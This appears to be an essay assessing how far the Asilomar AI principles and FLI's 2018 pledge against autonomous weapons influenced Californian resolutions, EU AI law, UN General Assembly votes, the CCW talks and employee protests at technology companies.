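Suppose 200 shopkeepers sign a letter against plastic bags, and three years later the town council bans the bags. The letter may have played no part in the ban. If the councillors quoted the letter in their debate, they had at least read it. If they had started drafting the ban before the letter appeared, the letter can't have given them the idea. If shops that never signed had stopped handing out bags before the ban, the letter might have helped create an expectation among shops beyond its signatories.

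Each kind of evidence has a weakness. People cite documents that support what they had already decided to do. One event can follow another by coincidence. Shopkeepers who didn't sign may have stopped giving out bags because bags became expensive. The evidence is much stronger when all three kinds support the same conclusion.

Similar wording is weaker evidence than any of these, because two groups that think about the same technology will often both conclude that "AI should be safe" without having read each other.

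### What California endorsed

California State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles on 5 April 2018, according to LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill ACR215* (2018). The state Senate passed it unanimously on 30 August. The next day, FLI announced in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that California had adopted "legislation".

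California's endorsement of the principles was a concurrent resolution, which records the opinion of the two houses. The governor doesn't sign it, it changes no statute, and nobody can be sued or fined for ignoring it. FLI acknowledged in the announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kiley presented the endorsement partly as good for business, saying it would help to "reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI.

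Josh Hoover, another Assembly member, introduced an almost identical resolution in June 2023. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) has its text and history. The resolution's only instruction was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Hoover. No organisation, not even FLI, registered support or opposition with the committee that considered it. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0 on its consent calendar, a list of measures expected to be uncontroversial. The Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August, and it went no further. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, wrongly lists it as enacted.

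Another AI resolution, *SCR 17* (2023), completed its passage that same day. In it, the legislators backed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House had published the year before. They also committed to "examining and implementing" its principles in their own laws, which was more than Kiley or Hoover had asked of them for the Asilomar list. By 2023, legislators who wanted to endorse a statement on AI had newer texts to choose from.

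The unanimous votes say little about how strongly the legislators felt, since the resolutions cost nothing and bound nobody.

### Six years of citations

The 2018 resolution came up again in April 2024, when the state Senate's Judiciary Committee considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models take precautions against catastrophes. The committee's background analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes the Asilomar principles as "Aspirational rather than prescriptive" and notes that the legislature had endorsed them. It also quotes FLI's 2023 pause letter at length. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

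The principles came up again in June 2025, in the committee's analysis of AB 316, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The bill bars a company sued over harm from AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It became law that autumn, so it is probably the closest the principles have come to a Californian statute.

These citations are documented, but there are reasons not to make too much of them. Most of the 2025 passage repeats the 2024 one word for word, and both analyses carry the initials CK, so both citations may come from one analyst's files. The 2025 analysis also quotes a "key admonition" from the principles, to recognise that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential", but no Asilomar principle contains that phrase. It comes from the committee's summary of the principles the year before. The actual principle calls for planning and mitigation in proportion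 to the risks, which is more demanding than recognising that they exist.

The argument for AB 316 also didn't come from the Asilomar principles. The bill's author and sponsors wanted companies that profit from AI to be held responsible for the harm it does, and the committee relied on ordinary negligence law and a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot. The committee didn't mention the Asilomar principle on the responsibility of designers and builders, though it was relevant.

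The requirements of SB 53, the 2025 law on safety frameworks, fit the Asilomar principle on catastrophic risk rather well. But *CalCompute* (2025), the Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, argued for protecting whistleblowers without citing the principles. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, so the principles may have had some distant influence on SB 53. Events after 2017 could explain the law just as easily, above all the arrival of ChatGPT and the fight over SB 1047.

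FLI founder Anthony Aguirre also testified to Vermont legislators in 2021, but the state did not endorse the principles as California had. An organiser's testimony is an attempt to spread a norm, and it is evidence of a norm only if the listeners act on it.

### From Asilomar to Brussels

The path to European law is longer, and its individual steps are easier to trace than the path as a whole. In 2018 AI4People, a group led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, published an ethical framework for AI. Its members compared 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar list, and found that four principles familiar from medical ethics covered most of their content: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. They added a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

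Floridi also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines based on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The overlap with AI4People is unlikely to be a coincidence, since "explicability" is a rare word and Floridi belonged to both groups. Belfield noted soon afterwards that Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, had strongly indicated that EU regulation would build on the expert group's work.

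The EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI had some lasting influence. A recital of the EU's AI Act of 2024 names the guidelines and lists their seven requirements, which include human oversight, safety, privacy and transparency. Recitals explain a law's purpose and can help a court interpret it, but they don't create duties of their own.

A series of documents links Asilomar to the AI Act, but the later ones contain very little that was unique to Asilomar. The seven requirements include nothing on superintelligence, the upper limits of AI or an arms race, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. The principles that were kept, such as safety and privacy, were also in other documents that AI4People compared, and the medical principles were decades old. If FLI had never held its conference, Floridi and his colleagues would have had five documents instead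 of six and would probably have written much the same framework.

Another recital looks closer to the Asilomar principles. It mentions the risk of AI models "self-replicating" or training other models, and the principles call for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves. But the drafters credited unnamed "international approaches", and by 2024 many researchers and governments were discussing this risk, so the resemblance suggests influence but doesn't establish it.

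Belfield also points out that over a dozen sets of AI principles followed the Asilomar list. Timing is the only evidence here that the list influenced them. Companies and governments were becoming interested in AI in those years, and some would have written principles anyway.

### The campaign that came first

Autonomous weapons were already on the diplomatic agenda when the letters appeared. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in early 2013, and the states in the CCW, the UN weapons convention, agreed late that year to discuss the subject. The first weapons letter appeared about twenty months later, in July 2015.

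But many AI researchers belonged to the campaign, and some of them talked to diplomats in person. Belfield thinks they played key roles in getting arms control groups to take up the issue, and in starting the UN process and keeping it going. He worked at the Cambridge centre that had helped to pay for FLI's first conference, so he was sympathetic but also well placed to know.

He explains their influence by treating them as an "epistemic community", political science's term for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and want the same policy. Nuclear strategists and scientists formed one before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Such experts tend to persuade governments when the issue is new and uncertain, good data exist, and the experts get involved early, can reach decision-makers, and are more united than their opponents.

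In 2020 AI researchers did well on most of these conditions. Ministers wanted to hear from them, and few diplomats could judge for themselves what a neural network could do. Letters were an easy way to show unity. A diplomat who saw thousands of researchers on one side could reasonably conclude that concern about these weapons was not a fringe view.

Belfield saw two weak points. Nobody could quantify the harm done by weapons that armies had hardly used. He also wondered whether researchers would stay united, since those who favoured working with the military might be the more cohesive group. The second doubt looks well founded, because prominent signatories of the pledge stayed quiet about Google's Pentagon agreement.

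### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), more than five years after the pledge. It adopted others under the same title in 2024 and 2025.

| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

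The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates that support was still at that level in October 2026.

These numbers are far above a third of the UN's 193 members, but they overstate how many governments have accepted a ban. The resolutions concern discussions and don't prohibit anything. The 2025 text, for example, was a request for the states in the CCW to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that a smaller group of more than 100 countries wants a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions.

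The campaign has many followers but few of the states that matter most, which Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states. Among the states that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained, Human Rights Watch identified China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors in military AI. Russia voted against it. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but voted against the one in 2025.

The researchers' letters were at most one part of the background to Austria's resolution. Several other events came much closer to the first vote than the 2018 pledge did. Seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2022, and more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiations in February 2023. That October, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law. The Secretary-General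 wanted a binding agreement by 2026, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted. Austria, which also had news of drones in Ukraine to consider, then put forward the resolution with 42 co-sponsors.

There is no well-known case of a government saying that one of the letters changed its vote. The letters may still have had an effect, since governments rarely cite petitions when explaining their votes. They probably helped most by making the campaign more credible in its early years, when "killer robots" sounded like science fiction and it mattered that the people who built AI took the idea seriously.

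### What Geneva decided

The talks moved a little faster in 2026. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards negotiating a treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The signatories of the pledge never had an agreed definition, since FLI left the term loosely defined.

In November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the convention's member states start negotiating rules. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most states favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express'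 *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block any decision.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Tegmark complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Governments that object to any limit have now agreed to work on a text, and campaigners can hold them to that agreement in 2028. But a text that every military power can accept may require very little of them.

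The campaigners could also pursue a treaty through the General Assembly. Its 2024 resolution created a forum on these weapons outside the convention, as Human Rights Watch pointed out. The Assembly can decide by majority, so it could start talks without Russia or the United States, although neither would have to sign the result.

### Would shaming work as it did for landmines?

When the pledge came out in July 2018, Yoshua Bengio told The Guardian that it might shame companies and armies out of building autonomous weapons. He said this had worked for landmines. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty that banned them, but American companies stopped making them because of the treaty and public shaming.

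The precedent is encouraging because it shows that a norm can restrain people who have not agreed to it. Cluster bombs are a similar case. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, though the United States had not joined that ban either. The company cited the political climate but also a fall in orders, so shame may not have been the main reason.

In both cases, though, the treaty came before most of the shaming took effect, and Bengio himself gave treaties part of the credit. A journalist asking an American company why it still made landmines could cite a ban signed by more than 120 governments, while someone asking a drone company about autonomous weapons today can cite a list on FLI's website.

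It was also easier to turn people against landmines. Campaigners could count the farmers and children who had lost legs and invite photographers to meet them, but figures on autonomous weapons are scarce, as Belfield noted. Anyone can recognise a landmine, while a drone's autonomy may depend on a software setting.

Belfield thought in 2020 that the prospects of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots looked similar to those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs at the same stage. That was generous, because each of those campaigns won its treaty about five years after it began, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was already seven years old when he wrote and is now thirteen. The landmine campaigners won so quickly partly because they gave up on the CCW, where states had failed to agree on a ban in 1996, and went to a separate conference that Canada organised for willing governments.

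The CCW can still ban a weapon before armies use it widely, as its members did in 1995 when they prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers. But autonomous drones are central to military plans in a way that blinding lasers never were.

Even a successful norm can weaken when countries feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they wanted mines for defence against Russia. They had accepted the ban years earlier under a legally binding treaty with monitoring and a formal withdrawal process. If such a treaty couldn't hold them, a norm that depends on online signatures and engineers' consciences is unlikely to survive a serious military threat by itself.

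### Armies want more autonomy

Military demand has grown a lot since 2018. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop reported on an internal memo of 30 November 2026 that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. Officers' budgets and careers will depend on autonomous systems, and people in that position seldom argue for banning them. The command's name doesn't show that its drones will choose human targets without approval.

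Activists cited by the Associated Press say that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike on their own, though not widely. Once many armies rely on such weapons, campaigners will need to persuade them to give the weapons up, which is harder than persuading them not to start using them.

Belfield wrote in 2020 that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" the relationship between the American military and technology companies. The effect proved more temporary than lasting, as the Pentagon later made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

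In February 2026, FLI's Tegmark called for legal limits, saying that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". The pledge had also called for laws, but its signatories offered their own restraint in the meantime. Tegmark's remark implies that such restraint isn't reliable, even from a company as determined as Anthropic.

### When staff invoke a norm against their employer

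Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from how people behave, and look at whether those who go against it feel that they have to explain themselves. The United States kept its landmines in South Korea, for example, but went to some trouble to justify this, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against mines. This is a better test than the protests at Google, which people sometimes take as proof that the norm is dead, because the company ignored them, and sometimes as proof that it is thriving, because so many employees objected.

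By this test, some norm about human control still exists. Even after signing an agreement with the Pentagon, Google said it opposed autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Russia also explained its votes on the 2023 resolution, according to the United Nations, but diplomats do this so often that it proves little.

But Google's phrase is much closer to a 2012 Pentagon directive than to the pledge. The directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon issued it before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched. Google may therefore be following the military's norm, which allows a good deal of autonomy, rather than the one that the researchers tried to establish in 2018.

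The norm has also weakened. Google gave way to its employees over Project Maven in 2018 but not over the Pentagon agreement of 2026. People can still invoke the norm, but an employer who ignores them now faces few consequences.

Alex Turner could hold DeepMind to a sentence in the pledge. But the employees who wrote to Pichai asked for something broader, and could have done so without the pledge.

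The clearest sign of a norm in the AI profession would be objections from people who never signed anything. Women's suffrage spread in a similar way after 1930, when some countries gave women the vote without a suffrage movement of their own. Anthropic may be an example in AI. It was founded in 2021, so it could not have signed FLI's pledge in 2018, yet it refused to drop its limit on autonomous weapons when the government threatened it. Nobody has shown that the pledge influenced this decision, and the company had its own reasons to worry about how the military would use its models. Researchers would learn more by asking young engineers whether they would build such a weapon, and whether they would expect their colleagues to think less of them for it, than by collecting another list of names.
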